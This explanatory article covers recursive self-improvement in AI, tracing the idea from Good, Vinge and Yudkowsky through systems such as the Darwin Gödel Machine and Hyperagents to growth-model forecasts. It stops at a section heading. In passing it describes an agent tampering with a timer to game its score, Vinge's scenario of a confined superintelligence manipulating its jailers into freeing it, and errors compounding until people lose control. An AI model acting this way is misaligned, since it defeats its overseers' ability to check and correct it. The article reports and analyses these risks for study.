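# Control and Predictability of Recursively Self-Improving AI Systems

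## Self-improving AI and the question of control

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps to build a better AI system, which then helps to build an even better one. Programmers call a procedure recursive when it takes its own output as its next input. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, explained the word with a family tree, in which you can list your ancestors by asking who your parents are, then asking the same about each of them, and so on. Self-improving AI would go in the other direction, with each system producing a more capable successor.

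For about sixty years, the idea of AI systems that design improved successors belonged mostly to theory and science fiction, and it raised a worry about control. People design the first system, but it is much less clear that they could predict what the tenth would do, or stop it if they disliked what it was doing.

### An argument from 1965

In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, Muehlhauser (2012) traced the worry back to 1951, when the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them at some stage "to take control". Later writers took up the version by the British statistician I. J. Good (1965), who presented it in one paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a long paper mostly about memory, meaning and the brain.

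He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines would be better designers still. The result, he wrote, would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

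The early steps are hard to fault because they follow almost directly from the definition. A machine that outperforms everyone at everything also outperforms them at designing machines. The explosion is the weak step. Even if a machine can design a better one, we can't infer how much better it would be or how long the design would take. If each round is harder than the last, progress may be slow or level off. Good offered no calculation. The nearest he came was a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television that a machine with human intelligence would be pointless because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good answered that if anyone could build such a machine, one at double the cost would fairly probably be ultraintelligent.

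He also took up an objection from science fiction, in which a machine refuses to design its replacement because it doesn't want to lose its job. He thought such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Good (1962) had already made the same reply, and also proposed that sooner or later there should be only one of these "oracles", under the control of the United Nations, since several might come into conflict.

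As Gizmodo pointed out, people who quote Good's passage on the intelligence explosion almost always leave out his proviso that the machine be docile. Good expected the machine to tell engineers how to control it, rather than leaving them to work that out. They would have to rely on its advice when they had no independent way to check it, so the proviso assumes much of the trust that control is supposed to provide. He did not explain how to make a machine docile.

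He still supported the project, and opened by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He put its value at perhaps a million times that of the economist J. M. Keynes, "although the sign is uncertain", because the human race might also become redundant. He thought the machine would more likely than not arrive before the end of the twentieth century, which did not happen. His guess about the method has proved more accurate. He suggested a very large artificial neural network, skilled in language, which people would teach through positive and negative reinforcement, much as they teach a child.

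### Vinge's singularity and Yudkowsky's seed AI

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought that Good had recognized the possibility of runaway machine intelligence but had not pursued its consequences. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence the Singularity, a point past which existing models of the world stop working, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

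Vinge considered two ways of keeping a superhumanly intelligent machine safe, confinement and built-in rules, and rejected both. He compared confinement to being locked in your house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over years of your own time, he argued, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set you free. He expected that rules strict enough to be safe would also make the machine less able, so competition would favour whoever left them out. The argument against confinement assumes that the machine wants to get out, and he gave no reason why it must. The argument about competition doesn't need that assumption, because it concerns how rival firms and states behave, which anyone can observe.

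Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit, did more than any other writer to turn the idea into a design goal. In a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1999) said that he had invented the term "seed AI" for an AI that understands its own source code, rewrites it to become more intelligent, then uses the new intelligence to rewrite it again, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can build radically new technology. He added that he was "certainly" not worried that it would become humanity's nemesis.

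Within two years, Yudkowsky was writing at book length about how to make such a system benevolent. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) thought it prudent to assume that nobody could forcibly constrain an advanced AI. He also ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would fail in the long run. Vinge had asked whether confinement would work, but Yudkowsky's approach made safety depend entirely on the system's goals.

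Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, also noticed a chicken-and-egg problem that Good's definition had hidden. An AI too weak to understand a complicated system is too weak to understand itself. A young seed AI would therefore have to start by improving only small parts of itself for which programmers had supplied simple, clear measures of performance. This fairly describes what AI agents were doing in 2026, although those systems look quite different from the ones he had in mind.

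### How people make an AI system today

Yudkowsky imagined a mind made of source code that a good enough programmer could read. The leading systems of the 2020s are different. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make them.

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units that loosely imitate the neurons of a brain. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. To train the network, engineers run enormous quantities of text, images or other data through it, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the next attempt is slightly better. The result is a model, a program whose abilities lie almost entirely in its weights. Engineers do not set the weights by hand, and nobody can reliably predict what a model will do by inspecting them, because researchers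 still understand the inner workings of models poorly.

Developers usually train a model in stages. A long first stage gives it broad abilities, and later stages, called post-training, sharpen particular skills and shape how it responds. Every stage uses compute, the computing power of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Before release, developers evaluate the model by testing its skills and checking for dangerous behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on these tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be once people use it.

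A model by itself only turns an input into an output. Developers add a scaffold of instructions, memory, tools (such as a web browser or a terminal for running programs) and code that passes the tools' results back to the model. The model and scaffold together make an agent, which can pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. Developers can improve a system by training new weights, writing a better scaffold or making the training code faster, so a successor, the next version of the system, may differ from the last in any of these ways.

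AI development involves many jobs. Data scientists develop the theory, programmers put it into practice, and systems engineers scale up toy models. Others look for new training data, and safety teams check the results. Agents can help with some of these jobs much more than others. According to the Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (2026), it may be some time before an AI can negotiate for an undigitised collection of scientific papers.

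### A small example

Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, built a small chatbot called Nanochat, about as capable as a model that OpenAI released in 2019. He spent months shortening its training time and got it down to just over two hours on a single machine. In March 2026 he gave the job to an agent he called Autoresearch, which cut the time to one hour and 48 minutes in two days and to one hour and 39 minutes five days after that. "I didn't touch anything," he said in an article carried by the Hindustan Times. Among other changes, the agent had picked better starting values for the training run and lengthened the stretch of text that the model attends to. Karpathy thought none of the changes were particularly novel, but he had missed them.

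He then released a stripped-down version for others to try, which clearly divides the work between a person and the agent. According to Garry's List, it has three files that matter. The agent edits one, the training code, then trains a small model for exactly five minutes, checks the score, keeps or discards the change, and repeats the process, all night if needed. A person writes another in plain English, telling the agent how to do the research. The third file stays fixed.

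The agent proposes changes and tests them. People decide what counts as an improvement and what the agent may alter, and they judge afterwards whether the results are worth having. The process is also not recursive, because a large model improved a small one that was far too weak to take over the agent's job.

An ordinary user can also have an AI system train and improve another model. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI system, in one prompt with no real detail, to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. The system did so without further help, and when he asked for improvements it tried many kinds, apparently with some success. The new model was still not very good, which Conitzer attributed largely to scale. He noted that companies presumably give ordinary users very little compute, while their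 own staff have far more, along with stronger models.

### Why the matter became pressing in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that Claude was already producing most of the company's code. In engineering, people still had to set the goal but no longer the method. In research, Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but people were still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. OpenAI had published a warning the previous December, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), and by the autumn leaders and researchers at several AI companies were issuing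 public warnings. Anthropic said that full self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. Some onlookers suspected that firms preparing to go public were exaggerating. Conitzer thought scepticism was healthy but questioned whether any company would advertise how damaging its product can be. Zittrain told the Harvard Gazette that anyone with a firm timetable struck him as "deluded or selling something".

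### How fast, doing what, with which goals, under whose control

Good's paragraph combined several questions that can have different answers. The pace of improvement depends on bottlenecks. Vinge could imagine the world changing within a month or two of the event, or a day or two, but admitted that he had only analogies to go on. A real laboratory needs chips for every experiment, and it needs the same chips to serve its customers. Slow improvement would give people more time to react, but it would not show them what a successor will do. That is a separate question, and it is difficult because developers learn about a new model mainly by testing it, and the tests have the gap described above.

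Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues the goals, and respects the limits, that its developers or users intend. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to make a program run faster and judges the result by a timer. The agent could find a quicker method, or it could tamper with the timer. Both get the same score, but the engineer wanted only the first. Misalignment requires no malice, and a more capable agent may be better at finding the wrong solution. The problem is more serious when AI improves itself, because the agent's output is the next system. Anthropic could imagine well-aligned models finding better safety methods than people have, but it could also imagine today's rare lapses compounding from one generation to the next until people lost control. In the Harvard Gazette interview, Zittrain said people might also ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better."

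Control differs from alignment. People can keep control of a badly aligned system if they watch it closely and can switch it off, and a well-aligned system might do no harm even if nobody controls it. Who has control also matters. Good wanted the United Nations to have it, but in 2026 a few competing companies did. Having a person approve each step may provide little control. Conitzer compared this to a judge deciding on bail after a program has labelled the defendant "high-risk" with little explanation. If experienced judges already tend to defer to a fairly simple program on a familiar matter, he argued, people will struggle to resist a superhuman system's arguments for an even stronger one.

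## What counts as recursive self-improvement

AI companies disagree on whether they are already doing recursive self-improvement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some use the term for any contribution AI makes to a better model, while others reserve it for AI that does the whole job alone. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, took the looser view in the same article, saying that a kind of recursive self-improvement had been going on for years, since developers use one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic takes the stricter view that the term means a system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", which by its own account it had not reached in June 2026.

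Thickstun and Anthropic can both be right, because they mean different things by "recursive self-improvement". Most real systems fall between the two meanings, and neither meaning helps much in classifying them. Classifying them requires looking at which part of the system changes.

### Policy, learning choices and mechanism

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from ordinary machine learning, in which a program learns if its performance on a task improves with experience, and then divides a learning system into three parts.

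The task policy, *h*, performs the tasks and may be a model alone or a model with its prompts, memory and tools. The learning choices, *B* (for "inductive bias"), determine how *h* changes with experience, and include the selection of training data, the training objective and the training algorithm. The mechanism *U* revises *B*. A component's function determines where it belongs, regardless of its form. An instruction to run tests before submitting code belongs to *h*, and a rule for choosing which corrected solutions to train on belongs to *B*, though each might be one line of English in a text file.

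Two equations describe a cycle of improvement, with *t* counting the cycles:

$$h_{t+1} = A_{B_t}(h_t, E_{t+1})$$

$$(B_{t+1}, U_{t+1}) = U_t(B_t, h_{t+1}, F_{t+1})$$

In the upper equation, the learning process *A* follows the current learning choices and uses new experience *E* to turn the current policy into the next one. In the lower equation, the current mechanism takes the learning choices, the new policy, and feedback *F* on performance and earlier attempts at improvement. It produces new learning choices and a new version of itself, which makes the revisions in the next cycle. If no change to a part passes the tests, that part keeps its old value.

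Pu and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that keeps submitting patches (small changes to a program) without testing them. The simplest fix is for the agent to add an instruction to its own prompt requiring tests, try the new prompt on unseen tasks, and then keep it. This changes only *h*, so the agent works better from then on but learns in the same way as before. A reminder that lasted for a single submission would not count even as this limited kind of self-improvement.

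The agent could instead change the rule that picks its training examples, so that more of them show corrected solutions to problems where it had skipped the tests. It checks the rule in a trial training run and keeps it. This changes *B*, so the agent will learn differently, but it still arrives at such rules the same way, by counting its failures and proposing one new rule.

In the recursive version, the agent replaces that procedure with one that searches over several candidate rules instead of adjusting one. To test the new procedure, the agent runs trial cycles of improvement and judges the resulting policies by the same external criteria and within the same total budget. If the new procedure passes, it becomes *U* and revises *B* from then on.

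Pu and colleagues count only this last agent as recursively self-improving. A system has to revise *U* and then use the revised version. It can qualify without being able to change everything about itself, since the recursive agent keeps the same goal, acceptance criteria and training algorithm as before. A system also need only aim at sustained gains, so one that gets worse could still qualify. Showing that a new mechanism is better takes a controlled comparison, in which researchers run the old and new versions from the same starting point with equal budgets.

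This definition is useful because you can often settle a case by reading a system's logs. But as Pu and colleagues acknowledge, the boundaries between the letters depend on what you count as the task. For example, if an agent's task is to improve other agents, what counts as *h* for that agent counts as *U* for the agents it improves.

### Who judges, and who is inside the system

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes systems mainly by their evaluator, meaning whatever scores a proposed change, such as a set of tests, a proof checker or a human rater. The survey calls improvement against a fixed external evaluator bounded self-refinement. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement, and no external evaluator stays fixed. Pu's recursive coding agent is fully recursive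 if changing the machinery is enough, but it is at best a halfway case under the survey's definition because it keeps its external tests.

Pu's line is more useful for sorting existing systems, because Chen and colleagues found almost nothing beyond theirs. In nearly all the work they surveyed, software generates the score while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. But their line is more relevant to control, because people can compare successive versions of a system as long as the measure stays the same. If the system can rewrite its own definition of "better", a rising score may mean only that the definition has changed.

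In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev (2026) describes an improving system that may include researchers, chips, evaluation procedures and the organisations that deploy new models. If a laboratory's staff use a model to build a better model, which then makes them more productive, the laboratory contains a recursive loop even if no model ever edits itself.

At the other extreme is a successor built without any human involvement. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build one by the end of 2028, according to the Hindustan Times. Elon Musk's statements could fit either view. He said in March 2026 that at his company xAI "every successive model is built by the one before it", but he added that the process was not yet fully automated, Mint reported.

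Burtsev's wide boundary helps distinguish the degree of automation from the strength of the feedback. The degree of automation is the share of the work that AI does without people. Feedback strength is how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of the research that produces the next improvement. A laboratory realizes only part of the potential gain, and Burtsev calls that fraction "operational closure".

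A laboratory can be highly automated and still have weak feedback if its agents work unsupervised but most of their results fail evaluation and few reach the next model. Feedback could be much stronger in a laboratory where people check every contribution, provided they do it quickly and good ideas go straight into the next model. Whether gains then build on one another also depends on how fast further progress gets harder, which researchers study with growth models.

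Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development, which the Los Angeles Times article also reports, measures how much work is delegated, not how much faster that work makes the next round. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes another property, whether a system can solve kinds of problems that it could not have solved before with any amount of running time. An agent can get better at improving itself without gaining this ability.

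### From the Gödel machine to Hyperagents

The oldest precise design exists only in theory. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described it in a 2003 technical report, *Gödel Machines*, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware and its own code, and a utility function, a formula for scoring outcomes. A part of the program called the proof searcher looks for a proof that rewriting some of the code would be useful by that score. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any of the code, including the proof searcher. The proof must also show that it is not worth searching longer for an alternative, and from this Schmidhuber derived that every rewrite is globally optimal. In *2006*, his 2007 review of the history of AI, he noted that this holds even for rewrites that destroy the proof searcher. An optimal rewrite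 could therefore end the machine's self-improvement.

A Gödel machine would meet Pu's condition as soon as it replaced its own proof searcher and used the new one, but the proofs it needs are hard to find. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved to help. For example, a testing tool that helps an agent in one setup may confuse it in another.

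Later systems replaced proof with trial and error. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes a short "improver" program that prompts a language model for better versions of a piece of code and returns the one with the highest score. The improver then worked on its own code, and each new improver was scored by how well it improved solutions to other problems. The language model, GPT-4, and the scoring stayed the same throughout. Average scores rose over one to three rounds on the task used to develop the improver, a puzzle about finding a hidden pattern in noisy data. One improved version then ran unchanged on five new tasks. On 3SAT, a standard logic problem, solutions from the original improver scored 21% and those from the improved one 75%, while on a harder assignment problem the gain was under two points. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral,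 performance fell as the rounds went on.

Zelikman and colleagues said that this was not full recursive self-improvement because the model stayed the same. It comes close by Pu's definition, since the improver revises itself and the revised version then makes further revisions. The disagreement is about how much of a system must be able to change.

The Darwin Gödel Machine scales up the same approach. It starts with one simple coding agent built on a model that is not retrained during the experiment. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads its own test logs, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its own code. The system tests the new agent on coding problems and archives it if it still works and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. In one run, scores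 dipped twice along the lineage that led to the best agent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from software projects, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned, among other things, to view files by line, to make several attempts at a problem, and to use another model to pick the best one. Newer models have nearly saturated SWE-bench, so the scores now matter less than how the designs compared. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent do all the editing, progress tapered off early, which suggests that the better agents were also better at making agents. The gains also lay in the scaffold, since with a newer model in both agents, the original solved 19% of a larger set of SWE-bench problems and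 the evolved one solved 59.5%.

The agents could not change the rules for the archive and for choosing parents, or the step that turns test results into an instruction about what to improve. People wrote these parts of the improvement mechanism. The design also assumes that an agent that gets better at coding will get better at editing itself, because editing an agent is a coding task. This reasoning does not extend to skills unrelated to coding, such as writing poetry.

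AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, works in a similar way but improves other programs. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. A language model writes altered versions of the programs in a database, the evaluator scores them, and the best correct ones return to the database to be altered again. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection. The output improves as measured by the user's evaluator, but the search procedure and evaluator stay fixed, so the process is not recursive by Pu's definition.

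But *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication and circuit design among AlphaEvolve's uses, and Chen and colleagues note that its discoveries feed back into the infrastructure of AI development. If a faster routine shortens the training of a new model, and that model later runs inside AlphaEvolve, there is a loop. The loop runs through the company, so it would count as recursive self-improvement for Burtsev.

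*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that comes closest to Pu's definition. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does some job, and a meta agent, which rewrites agents. The meta agent can edit the whole program, including itself. The model stays frozen, and in the main experiments people also fixed the tasks, the tests and the method for choosing parent agents.

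One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The hyperagents' score on unseen papers rose from zero to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for a reviewer that people had built by hand. The first agent scored zero because it failed to answer in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning to do so. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had customised for the task scored 0.59, but the difference from 0.71 was not statistically significant. On coding, hyperagents did about as well as the original Darwin Gödel Machine.

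A better test of recursion is whether the ability to improve has itself improved. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and on designing reward functions for a simulated robot, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 rounds to produce agents for a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The score rose by 0.63, while the original meta agent produced no gain under the same conditions. Transferring only the evolved meta agent gave a gain of 0.62, compared with 0.10 for transferring only the task agent, so almost all of the benefit came from the skill of making better agents. That skill was fairly mundane and involved keeping records of scores across generations and notes on what had worked and what to try next.

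Experience seems to help hyperagents improve sooner more than it raises the score they eventually reach. After 200 rounds of rewriting themselves on the grading task, experienced hyperagents scored 0.64 and those starting from scratch scored 0.61, a difference that was not significant. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

### Hard cases

Before training a model, developers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as how far each correction moves the weights. Software such as Auto-sklearn can search for good ones automatically, but Pu and colleagues don't count this as recursive self-improvement because Auto-sklearn changes *B* by a fixed procedure. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use an older scale by Roman Yampolskiy, on which optimising within a fixed framework is *weak*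 recursive self-improvement. Their example is automated search over network designs. Strong recursive self-improvement requires a system to improve its capacity to improve, and they found no deployed system that had convincingly done so. The two groups disagree mainly about what to call these systems, since both recognise that the search method stays the same. Karpathy's Autoresearch agent is a similar case, because it followed a routine that he had fixed.

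A model that trains on its own outputs seems a stronger candidate, because the process can run without new human text and each version learns from the last. But the training changes *h*, and it is recursive in Pu's sense only if the system also revises how it selects and uses its outputs, and how it makes those revisions. The models may not improve either. When successive generations train on data that earlier ones produced, the data lose variety and the models get worse, which researchers call model collapse.

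*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) attributes the problem to the lack of an independent signal of correctness, not the lack of people. A program that plays Go against itself generates all its own data, but the rules of the game determine who won. In formal mathematics, a proof checker verifies the results. Self-play produced superhuman Go and chess players using fixed, human-designed learning algorithms, so a system can improve greatly without the improvement being recursive. The difficult case is a broad one where the evaluator also needs to improve and there is nothing as reliable as the rules of Go to test the new evaluator against.

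Anthropic's definition excludes a laboratory where people approve every step, while Burtsev's can include it. Pu and colleagues say that the system must revise its learning choices "autonomously", but also that human approval may remain part of the process. These statements are consistent if "autonomously" refers to where the changes come from. A model that only carries out changes devised by staff is a tool. The process is recursive if the model finds the weaknesses, proposes changes to its training, and proposes better ways of finding such changes, even if a person approves each one. Human approval still matters a great deal for control.

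### Continual learning, general intelligence and the intelligence explosion

Continual learning means that a system keeps learning from new experience after deployment. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes changes that last for one episode, changes that persist into later episodes, and changes to the procedures that produce future changes. Continual learning requires only the second kind of change. An agent that remembers a user's preferences and a weapon that retrains its target recognition in the field are both continual learners, but neither has to change how it learns.

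Recursive self-improvement may require much less than general intelligence, which is competence over a wide range of tasks. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, argued that self-improvement could begin in a system that is good at writing code and little else. He thought such a system would be especially dangerous because it might not understand people or their goals. In Burtsev's model, self-amplifying progress likewise depends on the balance between feedback and difficulty, so it need not begin at any particular level of intelligence. Conversely, a generally intelligent system might never improve itself if it had no access to its own code or training.

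An intelligence explosion can result from recursive self-improvement, and people often confuse the two because Good argued directly from one to the other. In Burtsev's model, a self-amplifying process can start too slowly for anyone to tell it from ordinary progress, and can die out as research gets harder. A rapid rise in capability can also come from more chips, money or researchers. Turchin thought that even without recursion, many small gains in hardware, learning and code could multiply into a mild form of superintelligence.

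## How well the pace of improvement can be forecast

When AI systems do the research that improves AI, better software adds research effort, but the remaining improvements also get harder to find. Whether progress speeds up or dies away depends on which effect is stronger. Forecasters of self-improving AI compare the two with a short equation borrowed from economists, who use it to explain how technology advances in general.

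### A growth model with one decisive exponent

Let *S* be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a fixed stock of chips, and let *R* be research effort. Software then improves at the speed

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = g\,S^{1-\beta}R^{\lambda}$$

The constant *g* sets the overall pace. The exponent *β* describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If *β* is zero, each 10% gain takes as much effort as the last, and the larger *β* is, the faster the required effort grows. The exponent *λ* describes how much extra researchers speed up progress. At *λ* = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace, while a lower value means that they partly repeat each other's work.

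As long as people do the research, *R* grows about as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it, *R* rises in proportion to *S*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. In units where *R* = *S*, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = g\,S^{1+k}, \qquad k = \lambda - \beta$$

Integrating from *S* = 1 at time zero gives

$$S(t) = (1 - kgt)^{-1/k}$$

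or simply $e^{gt}$ when *k* = 0. If *k* is negative, *S* keeps rising but its growth rate falls towards zero, so progress fades. If *k* is zero, growth is exponential. If *k* is positive, each doubling takes less time than the last, and *S* becomes infinite at the finite time 1/(*kg*). Nothing physical can do that, so the equation must stop applying at some point before then.

Suppose that *g* is 1 per year. The table shows *S* for three values of *k* that differ only slightly.

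| Years | *k* = −0.2 | *k* = 0 | *k* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After four years the highest forecast is more than 160 times the lowest, so a small error in one exponent ruins the forecast. Waiting for data doesn't help much at first, because after a year the forecasts are still within about 25% of one another, and nobody measures AI progress precisely enough to tell them apart.

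Published estimates are usually of the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* instead of *k*. If research effort and software both grow at steady rates, the equation implies that software doubles *r* times for each doubling of effort. You can therefore estimate *r* from the era of human researchers by dividing the growth rate of software by that of research effort. Since *k* = *β*(*r* − 1), an *r* above 1 means acceleration and an *r* below 1 means fading. But *r* gives only the sign of *k*, and a forecast of dates also needs the size of *k*.

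### Estimates of the returns to research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month to explain how progress could either fizzle or accelerate. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles. If the next doubling instead takes only three papers, it lasts a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes three-quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would finish within eight months.

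Eth and Davidson took their empirical estimates of *r* largely from Epoch AI, a research non-profit that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI had compared how fast the computation needed to train image-recognition programs fell with how fast the number of researchers in the field grew. Its median estimate of *r* for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

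The range for image recognition includes values of *r* that give an infinite date and values that don't. With *λ* = 1 and the same starting pace as in the table, the infinite date is about 21 months away if *r* is 2.4 and three and a half years away if *r* is 1.4. If *r* is 0.8, there is no such date. The uncertainty is greater than this range suggests, because the number of researchers is a crude measure of research effort. Epoch AI also studied the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to use one.

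Eth and Davidson's best guess was higher, between 1 and 4. They reasoned that efficiency figures leave out better scaffolds and new abilities, either of which might double *r*. Those doublings are judgement calls, and Eth and Davidson acknowledged that the result is highly uncertain.

Software progress can be fast even if it fizzles. Eth and Davidson supposed that software is doubling every month when AI takes over all the research. At *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. They thought this was roughly comparable to the yearly gains of leading systems from software, chips and spending combined. At *r* = 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Planning for control would be difficult in the first case too, because it would begin with systems that can already do AI research unaided.

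*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* criticizes this whole approach. It describes the evidence for increasing returns as suggestive but very uncertain, because the data are weak and the models misspecified, and calls for targeted experiments. One reader replied that it would be better to study the barriers to automating real research tasks, such as how much data a system needs to learn something new. The two proposals are compatible. The equation assumes that AI can replace human researchers, and an exponent fitted to data on those researchers can't be used to predict when that will be possible.

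### Chips, training time and other brakes

All of these estimates come from years when the supply of chips was growing fast. If software improved partly because laboratories could run more and larger experiments every year, the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution by including gains that came from hardware.

In the growth model, research effort stays fixed if useful experiments always need such a large share of the available chips that a million AI researchers learn no more than a thousand would. The exponent *k* then falls from *λ* − *β* to −*β*. With the median estimate for image recognition, the software level reaches only about 7 after four years, instead of becoming infinite after three and a half.

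Eth and Davidson replied that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. AI researchers could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. They could catch bugs before a run and stop it once the answer is clear, or work on prompts and scaffolds, which need few chips. But Eth and Davidson also noted that each increase in computing scale may have opened up a fresh set of easy discoveries, which a laboratory with fixed hardware would not get. They lowered their best guess for *r* to between 0.5 and 2, a range that no longer strongly favours either outcome.

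Forecasts of the pace of improvement depend mainly on whether the experiments that matter come to need less compute, and evidence from inside the companies doesn't settle this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI linked the rise to both wider use of its coding agent and a larger supply of compute, and the two effects are hard to separate. New models still take more compute to train than their predecessors, according to the Hindustan Times, so their makers have to wait for data centres.

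A long training run can also occupy a large data centre for months, and a system that must retrain its successor from scratch has to wait for each generation. Eth and Davidson thought this would delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. If better methods made training 30 times as efficient, a company could train a system ten times as large in a third of the time.

Burtsev's model includes this delay explicitly. Its central quantity, a "recursive reproduction number" like the one for an epidemic, is the feedback that survives the development process divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Gains amplify when it is above 1. If the growth equation is written in terms of the logarithm of *S*, this number equals *λ*/*β*, the same *r* as before. In Burtsev's model, though, an extra gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle, however much research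 a company does. With a reproduction number of 1.4 and a six-month cycle, the gain can at most roughly double in a year. More chips or staff speed up progress but don't change the threshold for amplification.

Laboratories that learn from one another can also cross the threshold of 1 as a group, even if none would cross it alone. For example, if each gain at one of two companies leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at that company and 0.4 times as large at the other, the combined feedback is 1.1 and progress amplifies. A company that measured only its own feedback of 0.7 would wrongly conclude that progress was not amplifying.

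Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, asked instead when a runaway can be ruled out. Their condition matches the one above. If the growth rate of capability rises more than proportionally with capability, so that the exponent 1 + *k* stays above 1, capability becomes infinite at a finite date. If the exponent is at most 1 and the gain is bounded, it can't. They then converted electrical power, cooling, memory and bandwidth into ceilings on growth. The approach is attractive because a data-centre operator can measure these quantities. Its weak point, which they acknowledged, is that measuring the same progress on a different capability scale can change the exponent.

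In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate the size of an explosion that begins once AI can do all AI research. The estimate depends on the initial speed-up, the returns to further research, and how far software is from its physical limits. They guessed that there was about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. The distance to the limits is the hardest of the three to estimate. Eth and Davidson could say only that human intelligence is unlikely to be close to them.

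### How much AI research AI already does

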